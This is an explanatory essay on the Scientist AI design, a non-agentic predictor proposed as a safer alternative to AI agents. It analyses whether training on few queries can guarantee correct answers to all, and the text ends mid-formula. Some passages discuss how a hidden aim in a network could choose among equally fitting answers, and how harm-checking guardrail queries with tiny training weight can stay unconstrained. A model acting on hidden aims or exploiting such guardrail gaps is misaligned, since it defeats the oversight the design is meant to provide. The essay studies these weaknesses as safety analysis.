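# How Many Questions Can a Trained Predictor Be Asked, and What Can Training on Some of Them Guarantee?

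## What does it mean to train a network to answer any question?

Scientist AI is a design for an artificial intelligence that answers questions about the world and has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act by themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is now building the system. Its core is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings that training tunes step by step. The training aims to make the network return the correct probability that a statement is true, for any statement about the world and under any conditions attached to it.

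A question may be conditioned on one observation or on forty, and each further observation multiplies the number of possible questions, so training can include only a tiny share of them. How much we can infer about the network's other answers from good answers on that share depends on what "the correct probability" means and on what training does to a network.

### A garden with three variables

Take three statements about a garden on some particular day: it rains, the sprinkler is on, the grass is wet. Suppose it rains on 20% of days. The gardener runs the sprinkler on half of the days without rain but on only 10% of the rainy ones. Rain wets the grass nine times in ten, sprinkler or no sprinkler. The sprinkler alone wets it eight times in ten, and with neither the grass stays dry. These numbers fix the probability of every complete description of a day:

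| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability with wet grass | Probability with dry grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| yes | off | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| no | on | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| no | off | 0 | 0.40 |

The rules behind the table form a small world model, meaning an explicit description of how the variables arise from one another, from which we can derive answers.

A query is a pair (x, y), where x lists conditions and y is the statement in question. In the query "Did it rain, given that the grass is wet?", the condition is evidence, meaning something observed. The answer is a conditional probability, the fraction of the wet-grass probability that comes from rainy days. Rain and wet grass occur together with probability 0.018 (sprinkler on) + 0.162 (sprinkler off) = 0.18, and wet grass has probability 0.50 overall, so P(rain | wet) = 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36. If we also know that the sprinkler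 is on, the answer drops to 0.018 / 0.338, about 0.05, because the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass and the gardener seldom runs it in the rain.

Conditions can also be interventions. Suppose a visitor switches the sprinkler on without looking at the sky, which is written do(sprinkler = on). This act gives no information about the weather, so the probability of rain stays at 0.20, whereas observing the sprinkler on lowers it to about 0.05. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a textbook treatment of a similar garden, models the visitor's act by replacing the mechanism that normally sets the sprinkler and leaving the rest of the model alone. A query can combine evidence and interventions. For example, P(rain | wet, do(sprinkler = on)) is 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. Replacing do(sprinkler = on) with the observation that the sprinkler is on changes the answer to 0.05.

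So far we have taken the table as given. In practice, we have data and several candidate world models instead. Suppose there are two theories of the sprinkler: either the gardener runs it as described, or a timer runs it on half of all days, whatever the weather. Each theory has a prior probability of one half, and the data are three rainy days with the sprinkler off. Given rain on all three days, the probability that the sprinkler stays off is 0.9³ = 0.729 under the gardener theory and 0.5³ = 0.125 under the timer theory, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of the gardener theory to 0.729 / 0.854, or about 0.85. The probability that the sprinkler is on, given rain, is now a weighted average of its values under the two theories, 0.85 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.16.

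That number is the posterior answer, which follows from the prior and a fixed body of data. It can be badly wrong about the garden. If there really is a timer, the true frequency is 0.5. More observations would fix the error, but more computation on the same three days would not. The Scientist AI proposal uses "correct" to mean matching the posterior answer.

### Why one answer can be expensive

The query about rain and wet grass leaves out the sprinkler, so the calculation had to add up the days with the sprinkler on and the days with it off. Exact inference sums over every combination of values of the variables that a query leaves out. Writing out the sum in full takes two terms for one omitted true-or-false variable and more than a billion for thirty, and a query about the real world leaves out far more than thirty. Bengio and colleagues also use the example of rain and wet grass. Predicting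 wet grass from rain is easy, but inferring rain from wet grass means weighing snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause that the question leaves out.

A standard way to avoid computing the sum is to sample explanations at random, one after another, for each question. Such samplers can be slow and inaccurate, largely because they tend to stay near one group of good explanations and miss others. The 2025 design instead uses amortized inference, in which a network is trained once and then answers each query in a single fast pass.

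In the garden example, we could train the network on many days simulated from the world model. For each day, we give the network the state of the grass, take its answer q for the probability of rain, and penalise it by −log q if it rained on that simulated day and −log(1 − q) if it did not. Of the simulated days with wet grass, 36% have rain, so the average penalty on those days is −0.36 log q − 0.64 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.36. We don't need to compute the sum over sprinkler states, because the frequencies of the simulated days already account for it. The methods that Bengio and colleagues favour are more elaborate (among them generative flow networks, which learn to sample explanations in proportion to a score), but with them, too, the network returns exactly the desired probability at the global optimum.

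An amortized method relies only on its trained function, so its answers to problems unlike the training problems depend entirely on how well that function generalizes. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts amortization with direct methods, which work out each new problem from scratch and can spend more computation on an unfamiliar one.

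### The design

As of 2025, the Scientist AI had two parts. The world model is a network that proposes causal theories and weights them by posterior probability, under a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the theory. The inference machine is a second network that answers queries and can train on examples simulated from those theories. This division rests on the claim that stating how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go, for example, fit on one page of code, but strong play needs a large network, which can practise on as many games as the rules can generate. On this view, computation, rather than the amount of real-world data, limits the supply of training examples.

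Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, formalised the design around the question-answering network, which they call the Predictor and write as Q. Each valid statement in natural language, mathematics or code names one true-or-false variable. A causal model is a program that gives the rule by which other variables and chance determine each variable. The prior P₀ is a joint distribution over these models and the variables, and conditioning it on a dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior Pₙ. The Predictor's answer Q(y | x) estimates Pₙ(y | x). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

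A processing step rewrites most source texts in the dataset as records of who said what and when, and writes only measurements, program outputs and proofs as plain facts. Whether a recorded claim is true then becomes a latent variable, which never appears directly in the data and whose probability the predictor has to estimate. Users can ask about these variables too, and most questions worth asking are about them. For a hard query, a companion network called the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, and the system averages over the probabilities that Q assigns to them.

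Much of this is still a specification. The 2026 paper states what the rewriting step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

Definition 3.19 of the formal paper limits "any question" to a "countable family of queries of bounded token length". Tokens are the word fragments in which a network reads text. The vocabulary is finite and length is limited, so the family is finite, though astronomically large. A predictor assigns each query a number strictly between 0 and 1, to a fixed binary precision, and keeps no memory from one query to the next. Bengio and colleagues expect y to be short in practice and x to be a list of conditions joined by "and", each of which may offer alternatives joined by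 "or". One can picture a predictor as a column of numbers with one entry per query, and the posterior as one particular column.

The predictor must also answer queries about interventions, because the system is meant to guard against harm. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. Both are do() queries about the system's own output. The predictor has to answer them even though, strictly speaking, they fall outside the formal language in which Definition 3.19 builds its queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the repair to later work.

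Training then needs a measure of how far a column is from the posterior column. Requirement 3.34 is that this measure, the objective J, is never negative and that J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query in the family. A trained network can approach Pₙ without reaching it. For example, the probability of wet grass given no rain and no sprinkler is exactly 0, but the predictor returns only numbers above 0.

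### Why there should be only one right answer

Requiring a single optimum matters for safety as well as for the mathematics. Bengio and colleagues tie agency to choice, saying that a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing else separates them. Ordinary training leaves room for such preferences because many networks can fit the same data equally well.

In the garden example, suppose the records had covered only days without rain. The gardener theory and the timer theory agree about those days, so a learner that only has to fit the data could settle on either. Asked how probable it is that the sprinkler is on when it rains, it might answer 0.1 or 0.5 with the same training loss. If a network somehow acquired a hidden aim, that aim could decide which answer it gives. With equal priors, the posterior weights both theories equally and gives 0.3, and J penalizes every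 other answer. At J = 0, each entry in the column has only one permitted value, so a hidden aim could not change it.

One of the two known exceptions is a question whose conditions have probability zero. Conditional probability is a ratio, and in this case the ratio is 0/0. For example, "The grass is wet, it did not rain and the sprinkler was off" describes an impossible day in the garden model, so any answer to a question about that day is as good as any other. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a real vulnerability and would exclude inconsistent questions. That is easy with three variables, but an inconsistency may be hard to spot in a page of conditions written in ordinary English.

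Self-fulfilling forecasts are the other exception. Suppose the gardener reads a published forecast for the sprinkler and follows it, running the sprinkler on 90% of days after a forecast of 0.9 and on 10% after a forecast of 0.1. Every forecast is then accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish. The 2026 design instead asks the predictor how probable it is that the sprinkler runs given do(forecast = 0.9). That question has one answer, 0.9, and the same question about any other forecast value also has one answer. Ordinary program code, rather than the network, then chooses which forecast to publish, so people can read and audit the criteria.

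As an argument about the optimum, this is sound. It removes a freedom that most ways of training a network leave wide open.

### Near the optimum

No finite training run ends at J = 0. Bengio and colleagues concede that, with finite resources, the network "cannot compute the most accurate answer for every possible query". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, Bengio said that neural nets are "always going to make mistakes". In practice, then, it matters how much we can infer about any given answer from a small value of J.

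In the 2026 paper, J takes the form of an average of losses on individual queries, weighted by a training-query distribution π, which sets how often training draws each query. The paper leaves the loss on a single query open. Take squared error as an illustration, so that

J(Q) = Σ π(x, y) · (Q(y | x) − Pₙ(y | x))²,

with the sum running over the whole query family. No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and the squared error on a query is at most J(Q) / π(x, y).

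Suppose training reduces J to 0.0001. For a query that makes up 1% of the training distribution, the squared error is at most 0.01, so the predictor's answer is within 0.1 of the correct one. For a query with a weight of one in a million, the bound on the squared error is 100. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the predictor could return any probability for that query and still satisfy the bound.

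An ordinary mistake can fall in that gap. For example, a network might learn the garden well but treat do(sprinkler = on) as an observation that the sprinkler is on. Asked for the probability of rain given wet grass and that intervention, it returns 0.05 when the correct answer is 0.22. The squared error is about 0.028. If π gives the query a weight of one in a million, the mistake adds less than 0.00000003 to J, which is too little for anyone to notice in the training loss.

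This is consistent with the convergence claims in the two papers, since the error on each query goes to zero if every query has positive weight and J goes to zero. But the smaller a query's weight, the further J must fall before it tightly bounds the error on that query, and in a family this large most weights must be tiny. Bengio and colleagues describe their framework as turning the problem of generalizing from training to deployment into one of optimization, in which J is driven down until Q matches Pₙ. That description is fair if J reaches zero. If it doesn't, the generalization problem remains, because J is an average and π determines how much each error counts. The same paper later notes that a predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries after finite training.

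The 2026 design gives important queries more weight by requiring that the harm queries the guardrail uses together make up at least a fixed share of π. But that share is divided among all the situations in which someone might ask about harm, so a particular query can still have almost no weight.

The argument from uniqueness weakens in the same way. Every entry in the column is fixed at J = 0, but at J = 0.0001 a predictor that is perfect elsewhere can give arbitrary numbers for any set of queries with combined weight at most 0.0001, and there are a great many such sets. The safety theorem in the 2026 paper therefore relies not only on uniqueness but also on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss.

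Real training constrains the network even less, because it adjusts the network on a finite number of queries drawn from π instead of computing the full average. A query that is never drawn has no effect on training, so the network answers it using whatever settings it shares with the queries that were drawn.

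## How many queries are there, and what does training on a few of them settle?

How many queries training leaves out depends on what a query can contain, and the garden is small enough to count by hand. Pick one of its three variables as the target y. Each of the other two can be unknown, known to be true or known to be false, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible sets of evidence for that target and 27 queries in all. With n true-or-false variables, the same reasoning gives n·3ⁿ⁻¹ queries. (We don't need separate queries for "y is false", whose probability is one minus the probability of y.)

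Interventions give each of the other variables two more options, since someone can also set it to true or false from outside. The count rises to n·5ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75 for the garden.

The table below also gives the share of all the queries that 10¹⁵ distinct training queries would include. That number is generous, since training on a million new queries a second would take about 32 years to reach it.

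| Variables | Queries with evidence only | Share included in training | Queries with evidence and interventions | Share included in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | all | 75 | all |
| 20 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | all | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | all |
| 50 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.9 × 10³⁵ | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁹ | 6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁷¹ | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁷ |

The training budget is enough to cover every query on 29 variables, or on 20 if we allow interventions. Even a budget a thousand times larger would cover only 35 variables, or 24 with interventions.

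There are far fewer short queries. A query drawn at random from the evidence-only list for 100 variables has about 66 pieces of evidence, and nearly all queries on the list are similarly long. Only about 2 × 10¹⁴ have seven pieces of evidence or fewer, so the budget would cover all of them. But 100 variables is very few for a system in which every valid sentence names a variable. With a million variables, there are 2 × 10¹⁸ queries with exactly two pieces of evidence.

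### Richer questions

So far each query lists plain facts. The 2026 design of Bengio and colleagues also allows conditions built with "and", "or" and "not", such as "it rained or the sprinkler was on, but not both". A day in the garden has eight possible complete descriptions, and a condition is defined by which of these it permits, so there are 2⁸ = 256 different conditions. For n variables there are 2^(2ⁿ), a number with more than 300,000 digits when n = 20. The design's limit on query length excludes almost all of these, because most conditions on 20 variables have no description much shorter than a list of about a million yes-or-no entries, one for each complete description of the world.

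Queries also add new variables to the formal language. For every pair of conditions, Bengio and colleagues add variables for the binary digits of the answer the system releases, so that a query can cover what happens after a particular forecast. The garden's 256 conditions form 65,536 pairs. With 16 digits per answer, these pairs add more than a million variables, all of which can appear in further queries.

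A counterfactual query compares several versions of the same day. For example, given that the sprinkler was on and the grass was wet, would the grass have been dry if the sprinkler had been off? In the garden, the probability is about 0.95, because it seldom rains when the sprinkler is on. Each variable could take a different value under each intervention on the other two, so we can treat "wet grass with the sprinkler forced off" as a separate variable. The garden has 27 such variables, counting the three ordinary ones, so the first formula gives 27·3²⁶, or about 7 × 10¹³ queries. Many are trivial because, for example, forcing the sprinkler on or off doesn't affect the rain, but a network still has to learn this.

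Queries in ordinary language are harder to count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, but the number of distinct questions is far smaller, because nearly all of these strings are gibberish and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. The predictor still takes strings as input, however, and it should give the same answer to every paraphrase of a question.

### One network for all of them

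In *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, Strauss and Oliva (2021) give the example of a doctor whose patients have had different tests. Training a separate model for every combination of known and unknown facts would require exponentially many models, as *Query Training* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues, 2020) also points out. Both papers instead train one system, which receives the known values and a mask marking which values are known. Training draws the mask at random, so the query varies from example to example, and the system uses the same settings for every query. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues expect their network to generalize to queries it never saw in training.

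Masked diffusion models, language models that can fill in missing tokens in any order, train on a similarly large family of queries. For a text of L tokens, an ordinary left-to-right model learns L prediction problems. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, point out that a masked diffusion model learns exponentially many, because any set of tokens can be missing. A model at the training optimum would solve them all, much as the Scientist AI predictor would. But the trained models tested in the paper had small errors on the easy problems and large errors on the hard ones.

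### Without assumptions, the other answers stay open

Even if training succeeds completely, so that the network returns the exact posterior for every query in the training set, we can't conclude anything about a query outside the set without a further assumption. We described a predictor as a column of numbers with one entry per query. If each entry has 16 binary digits, it can take about 65,000 values. Whatever the network answers to the untrained query, there is one column in which that answer is right and about 65,000 others in which it is wrong, all identical on every other query. These columns all contain the same training answers, so those answers give no reason to prefer one column over another.

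The rules of probability exclude most of these columns. For example, given the garden's other 26 answers, they force P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) to be about 0.05, which excludes a column with 0.9 in that place. But applying these rules already assumes a link between one query and another.

In the 1990s David Wolpert developed this line of thought into the no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning, which is learning from examples with known answers. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) illustrates them with a small example. Suppose three yes-or-no cases remain outside training, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Any learner's three predictions contain no errors for one of these sets, one error for three sets, two errors for three sets, and three errors for one set. If all eight sets are equally likely, the expected error rate is one half, no matter how the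 learner used its training data. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the general result that, averaged over all possible distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on points outside the training set.

Probabilities complicate this a little, because squared error depends on how far off an answer is. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, always answering 0.5 gives an average squared error of 1/12, while always answering 0 gives 1/3. But a network can answer 0.5 without any training, and the training answers still don't help it do better than that.

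The disputable assumption is "equally likely", which makes learning impossible by construction. Nobody expects the answers to real questions to be scattered like that. Wolpert himself later emphasized, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), that how well a learner generalizes depends on how well its way of guessing matches the real world. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) likewise starts from the point that deductive logic doesn't require any relationship between seen and unseen data. Every learner therefore relies on an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some answers for unseen cases over others.

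The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories, and together with the data it determines which column is correct. But the network doesn't start with that column. On queries it wasn't trained on, its answers depend on its own inductive bias, which comes from its architecture and training method, and nothing guarantees that this bias agrees with the prior.

A preference for simple functions can disagree with a preference for short theories, even if both are biases towards simplicity. Short rules can imply complicated answers, as in Go, so a network that prefers simple functions won't necessarily find what a short theory implies. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the related point, about neural networks in general, that how simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it, and that a preference for simple models is "a special and substantive assumption about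 what models are good".

### Image classifiers work anyway

Networks do generalize, as image classifiers show. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades per pixel, and that number has about 2.4 million digits. Any training set includes at most a tiny fraction of them, yet networks tell cats from dogs quite well. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) offers an explanation from physics. Networks work well only on an exponentially tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but the laws of physics also confine natural images to a tiny fraction of all imaginable ones.

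According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the biases of neural networks suit a surprisingly wide range of real problems, and even networks designed for images provably have useful biases for tabular data. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) shows that, for certain structured problems, a network can learn the structure from the training data without being given it in advance. These results are compatible with no free lunch, which rules out success on all problems but leaves open that many important ones have structure a network can learn.

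So training on a tiny share of the possible queries doesn't imply bad answers. This is less reassuring for a predictor meant to answer *any* query. We judge an image classifier on photographs much like those it was trained on, and we don't care about its output on random static, which has no correct label. But a query with a strange list of conditions has a correct answer as long as the conditions are possible, and the predictor is imperfect under the objective J until it returns that answer. Small changes also matter more in a query than in an image. Changing one pixel rarely turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but adding "the sprinkler is on" to the evidence of wet grass lowers the probability of rain from 0.36 to 0.05.

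### The answers depend on one another

One joint distribution determines the answers to all queries without interventions, and for n true-or-false variables, specifying that distribution takes only 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. The count of queries therefore also overstates how many answers must be learned separately.

For the garden that means seven numbers. They can be the probability of rain, the probability that the sprinkler is on with and without rain, and the probability of wet grass for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. Multiplying these gives the eight entries of the garden table, and adding and dividing entries gives the other 20 answers. So if we assume that the answers are coherent, meaning they agree with one another under the rules of probability, training on the right seven queries settles all 27.

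As the number of variables grows, the share of queries needed to determine the rest shrinks. For 49 variables, 10¹⁵ training queries are less than a billionth of the total, but they exceed the 5.6 × 10¹⁴ numbers required and so can determine the answers to all the other queries. For 100 variables, the requirement is 1.3 × 10³⁰ numbers, which is again far out of reach unless the world model has a simpler structure with fewer parameters.

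Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2022) make use of this redundancy in *Training and Inference on Any-Order Autoregressive Models the Right Way*. They count n·2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns of target and evidence, ignoring the variables' values. By the chain rule, the probability of several facts together is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The result is the same in any order, so a network that learns every pattern learns the same distribution many times over. Shih and colleagues kept one pattern for each set of variables, 2ⁿ − 1 in total, and trained more on the patterns that come up most often in use. Their network fitted text, images and tables better than earlier ones did. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of patterns from 6 × 10³¹ to 10³⁰. The number still grows exponentially with n, so the network still has to generalize across patterns.

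Redundancy can also let a system avoid predictions it makes poorly. On Sudoku puzzles, the masked diffusion model of Kim and colleagues had an accuracy below 7% when it filled in the cells in random order. Without further training, it reached almost 90% when it used its own output probabilities to choose which cell to fill next. It could avoid the hard predictions because an easier order led to the same solution.

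These savings depend on coherence, which the posterior has by definition and a trained network need not have. The definition of a predictor allows any column of numbers. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues warn that their network may give one value for P(x | y)·P(y) and another for P(y | x)·P(x), although the two are equal under the rules of probability. Their training pushes the two values together without making them equal. So seven correct answers about the garden let *us* work out the other 20, but they don't make the network return them. (Whether a practical network could carry out the necessary sums for a hundred variables is a further difficulty.)

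The argument also doesn't cover interventions. The garden table is equally consistent with a world in which the gardener usually leaves the sprinkler off when it rains and one in which running the sprinkler makes rain less likely. All 27 answers without interventions are the same in both worlds, but P(rain | do(sprinkler = on)) is 0.20 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

### Most combinations never come up

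A system that answered a million queries a second for a century would answer about 3 × 10¹⁵ of them, which, like the training set, is a negligible fraction of 10⁴⁹. Errors on queries that no user asks and no part of the system generates do no harm. For practical purposes, then, a measure of coverage should weight each query by how likely it is to arise instead of counting all queries equally.

However, many of the queries that do arise will be new. Suppose the doctor in Strauss and Oliva's example can order 40 yes-or-no tests, any of which a patient may have skipped. There are then 3⁴⁰ possible records, about 10¹⁹, or more than a billion for every person alive. Many healthy patients will have identical records, but a long record with several unusual results will often match no earlier record exactly. The guardrail in the 2026 design has the same problem. Its harm queries include the context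 in which the system is about to release an answer. Bengio and colleagues allow that context to contain a history of earlier queries, and a long history is unlikely to occur twice.

The count therefore proves only that, beyond a few dozen variables in unrestricted combinations, no feasible training run can include every query, so the predictor has to answer nearly all of them by generalizing. Good answers in training then guarantee good answers elsewhere only under some further assumption, such as that the network's inductive bias suits the problem. The count gives us no reason to think that every such assumption is false, but it does mean that anyone who promises correct answers to all queries needs to state one and give evidence for it.

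### Impossible evidence

Training could not settle some queries even if it included them. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define the posterior answer only when the conditions and the dataset together have positive probability under the prior, which rules out evidence such as wet grass on a day with no rain and the sprinkler off. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare this case to the principle of explosion, the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction.

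None of the garden's 27 queries has this defect, because the impossible combination includes all three variables and leaves none to be the target. If we add a fourth variable, such as whether the cat is indoors, there are 108 queries, and the only undefined one asks for the probability that the cat is indoors given the impossible combination. As we add more variables, the share of undefined queries rises towards 1/27, because any new variable can be the target and any of the other new ones can be part of the evidence.

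If 100 variables contained 33 separate trios like the garden, each with one impossible combination, about 70% of all evidence-only queries would have impossible evidence, because long lists of randomly chosen conditions tend to contain a contradiction. Excluding those queries would still leave about 5 × 10⁴⁸.

A designer could define 0.5 as the correct answer whenever the evidence is impossible, instead of excluding these cases. That restores a single optimum in theory, but the network must then learn to recognise impossible evidence.

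It also matters whether a condition is observed or imposed. In the garden model, nobody can *observe* wet grass on a day with no rain and the sprinkler off, but someone can wet the grass with a bucket of water. Under do(grass = wet), the evidence "no rain, sprinkler off" keeps its usual probability of 0.40, so queries about that day have definite answers.

Hypothetical scenarios can contain hidden contradictions. To stop forecasts from influencing events, the 2025 proposal lets users ask what would happen if the system's output had no effect on the world, for example because someone deleted it immediately. Bengio and colleagues note that if such a scenario flatly contradicts the training data, any probability can appear valid. As a precaution, they suggest having a second copy of the system assess whether revealing the answer might cause harm.

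A query with very improbable evidence has a correct answer, but the predictor may never learn it from training. Suppose the training queries come from simulated days, and a piece of evidence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ per day. In 10¹⁵ simulated days, it has about one chance in a thousand of appearing. The optimum determines the answer to a query with that evidence, but the training run will most likely leave the answer as undetermined as if the evidence were impossible.

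## Could a network of practical size answer every query correctly?

Even a predictor trained on every query in the family, with the best possible settings, would have a fixed size and answer each query in one pass, with a fixed amount of arithmetic. Some queries may need more arithmetic than that to answer correctly.

The obstacle is computation, not storage. A short program can compute any posterior answer from a short world model, but it adds up 2ⁿ terms if the query leaves out n true-or-false variables. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. By the same generous standard, a network counts as practical if its size is polynomial in the length of the query.

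### A lamp and a hundred coins

A machine tosses a hundred fair coins and one fair master coin. It also has a printed list of conditions. Each condition names three of the hundred coins and a face for each, and it holds if at least one of them shows its named face (for example, "coin 4 heads, or coin 17 tails, or coin 60 heads"). If the master coin lands heads, a lamp lights only when the hundred coins satisfy every condition on the list. If it lands tails, the lamp lights only when all hundred coins land tails. Given the list and a lit lamp, what is the probability that the master coin landed heads?

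Write φ for the list and #φ for the number of outcomes of the hundred coins that satisfy it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely outcomes, so "heads and lit" has probability ½ · #φ/2¹⁰⁰, while "tails and lit" has probability ½ · 1/2¹⁰⁰. Bayes' rule then gives

P(heads | lit, φ) = #φ / (#φ + 1).

A version with two coins is small enough to check by hand:

| Conditions on the two coins | Outcomes that satisfy them | Probability that the master coin landed heads |
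|---|---|---|
| At least one is heads | 3 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one is heads | 2 | 2/3 |
| Both are heads | 1 | 1/2 |
| The first is both heads and tails | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0 if nothing satisfies the list and at least 1/2 if something does. A predictor whose error is always below 1/4 therefore reveals whether the list can be satisfied at all. (The rule for tails ensures that the lamp can always light, so the evidence is never impossible.)

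Deciding whether such a list can be satisfied is a problem called 3-SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. For 3-SAT, the proof is an outcome that satisfies the list. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so an efficient predictor for lamp queries could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently.

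Allowing larger errors doesn't help much. We can add ten coins that must also land tails when the master coin lands tails, but can land either way when it lands heads. The answer becomes 1024·#φ / (1024·#φ + 1), which is 0 if φ has no solution and above 0.999 otherwise, so even a predictor with errors as large as 0.49 would solve 3-SAT.

These results concern Bayesian networks, world models like the garden's that give each variable's probabilities in terms of its direct causes. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) traces them back to Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too, and that random sampling can't do it efficiently unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP. Dagum and Luby's *An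 Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) notes that this holds even with a single piece of evidence. In the lamp example, building the list into the machine would leave the lit lamp as the only evidence.

An exact answer p also gives the number of satisfying outcomes, #φ = p/(1 − p). Counting problems of this kind form the class #P, which theorists believe is much harder than NP. Restricting the conditions seldom makes counting easy. *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) showed that even approximate counting is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula covered in the paper. For example, suppose each condition only forbids two particular coins from both landing heads. A satisfying outcome always exists, because all tails meets every condition, but nobody knows an efficient way to estimate the number of satisfying outcomes in general.

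### One network for every list

We might hope to train a network specially for the lamp. There are 161,700 ways to choose three coins from a hundred and eight ways to assign faces to them, so there are 1,293,600 possible conditions. If we give the machine a switch for each condition, one fixed world model covers every list, and the evidence includes which switches are on. The machine checks one condition at a time and records whether all have held so far, so no variable in the model needs a large table of probabilities. The model is easy to write down and simulate. The hard part is reasoning backwards from the lit lamp for whichever list the query contains.

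The class P/poly consists of the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on how hard that circuit is to find. A trained network is such a circuit, however much training it took. If, for every number of coins, some network of polynomial size answered all lamp queries with errors below 1/4, then all of NP would lie in P/poly.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if a network of practical size could answer every query correctly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a series of problem classes, or levels, that starts with NP. First-level problems are about whether some move works, second-level problems are about whether some move works against every reply, and each further level adds another turn. After a collapse, every problem in the hierarchy could be restated as a second-level problem,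 however many turns it has. Few complexity theorists expect that, but nobody has ruled it out.

The weaker assumption that P ≠ NP would not be enough for this result. P is the class of problems that a single efficient program solves at every input length. Even if 3-SAT has no such program, a network could in principle contain useful numbers that no program could find in reasonable time. Running the network a few thousand times per query, as a system that proposes intermediate statements might, doesn't avoid the result, because the total work is still polynomial.

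The query family in the 2026 design is finite, so at least one network, an astronomically large lookup table, answers every query correctly. Unless the hierarchy collapses, the required network size grows faster than any polynomial as the length limit rises, but this growth rate doesn't determine how large a network a hundred coins would need.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring training closer to the single optimal solution. This argument for the design is weaker if no network of practical size can reach J = 0. Even the best practical network would then be wrong about some queries. The optimum over all columns of numbers is still unique, but the best network of a given size need not be, because two networks can have equal values of J and be wrong about different queries.

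### Where P versus NP stands

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote about it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, however, wrote in late November that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far", according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). The article also reports that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP.

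If P = NP after all, polynomial-time methods could approximate every lamp query, because a fast satisfiability solver can also be used to estimate counts. These methods might still be too slow to use.

The exponential-time hypothesis was a related conjecture that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is still more than any polynomial. The algorithm also counts solutions, so it can answer lamp queries exactly.

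The algorithm is unlikely to help in practice. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is at least n for 16 to 65,536 coins, so in that range the algorithm is no faster than trying every outcome. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the search methods in existing solvers. The hardness results of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby don't depend on the hypothesis, but some estimates of exactly how fast inference time must grow did, and those are no longer supported.

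### A proof about exact sums

The lamp argument depends on an unproved assumption about the hierarchy. An unconditional proof has existed since November 2026 for exact sums and for a restricted kind of computation.

Suppose n workers each pick one of n jobs, independently of one another, and worker i picks job j with probability aᵢⱼ. The probability that every job gets exactly one worker is

perm(A) = Σ a₁,σ(1) · a₂,σ(2) · … · aₙ,σ(n),

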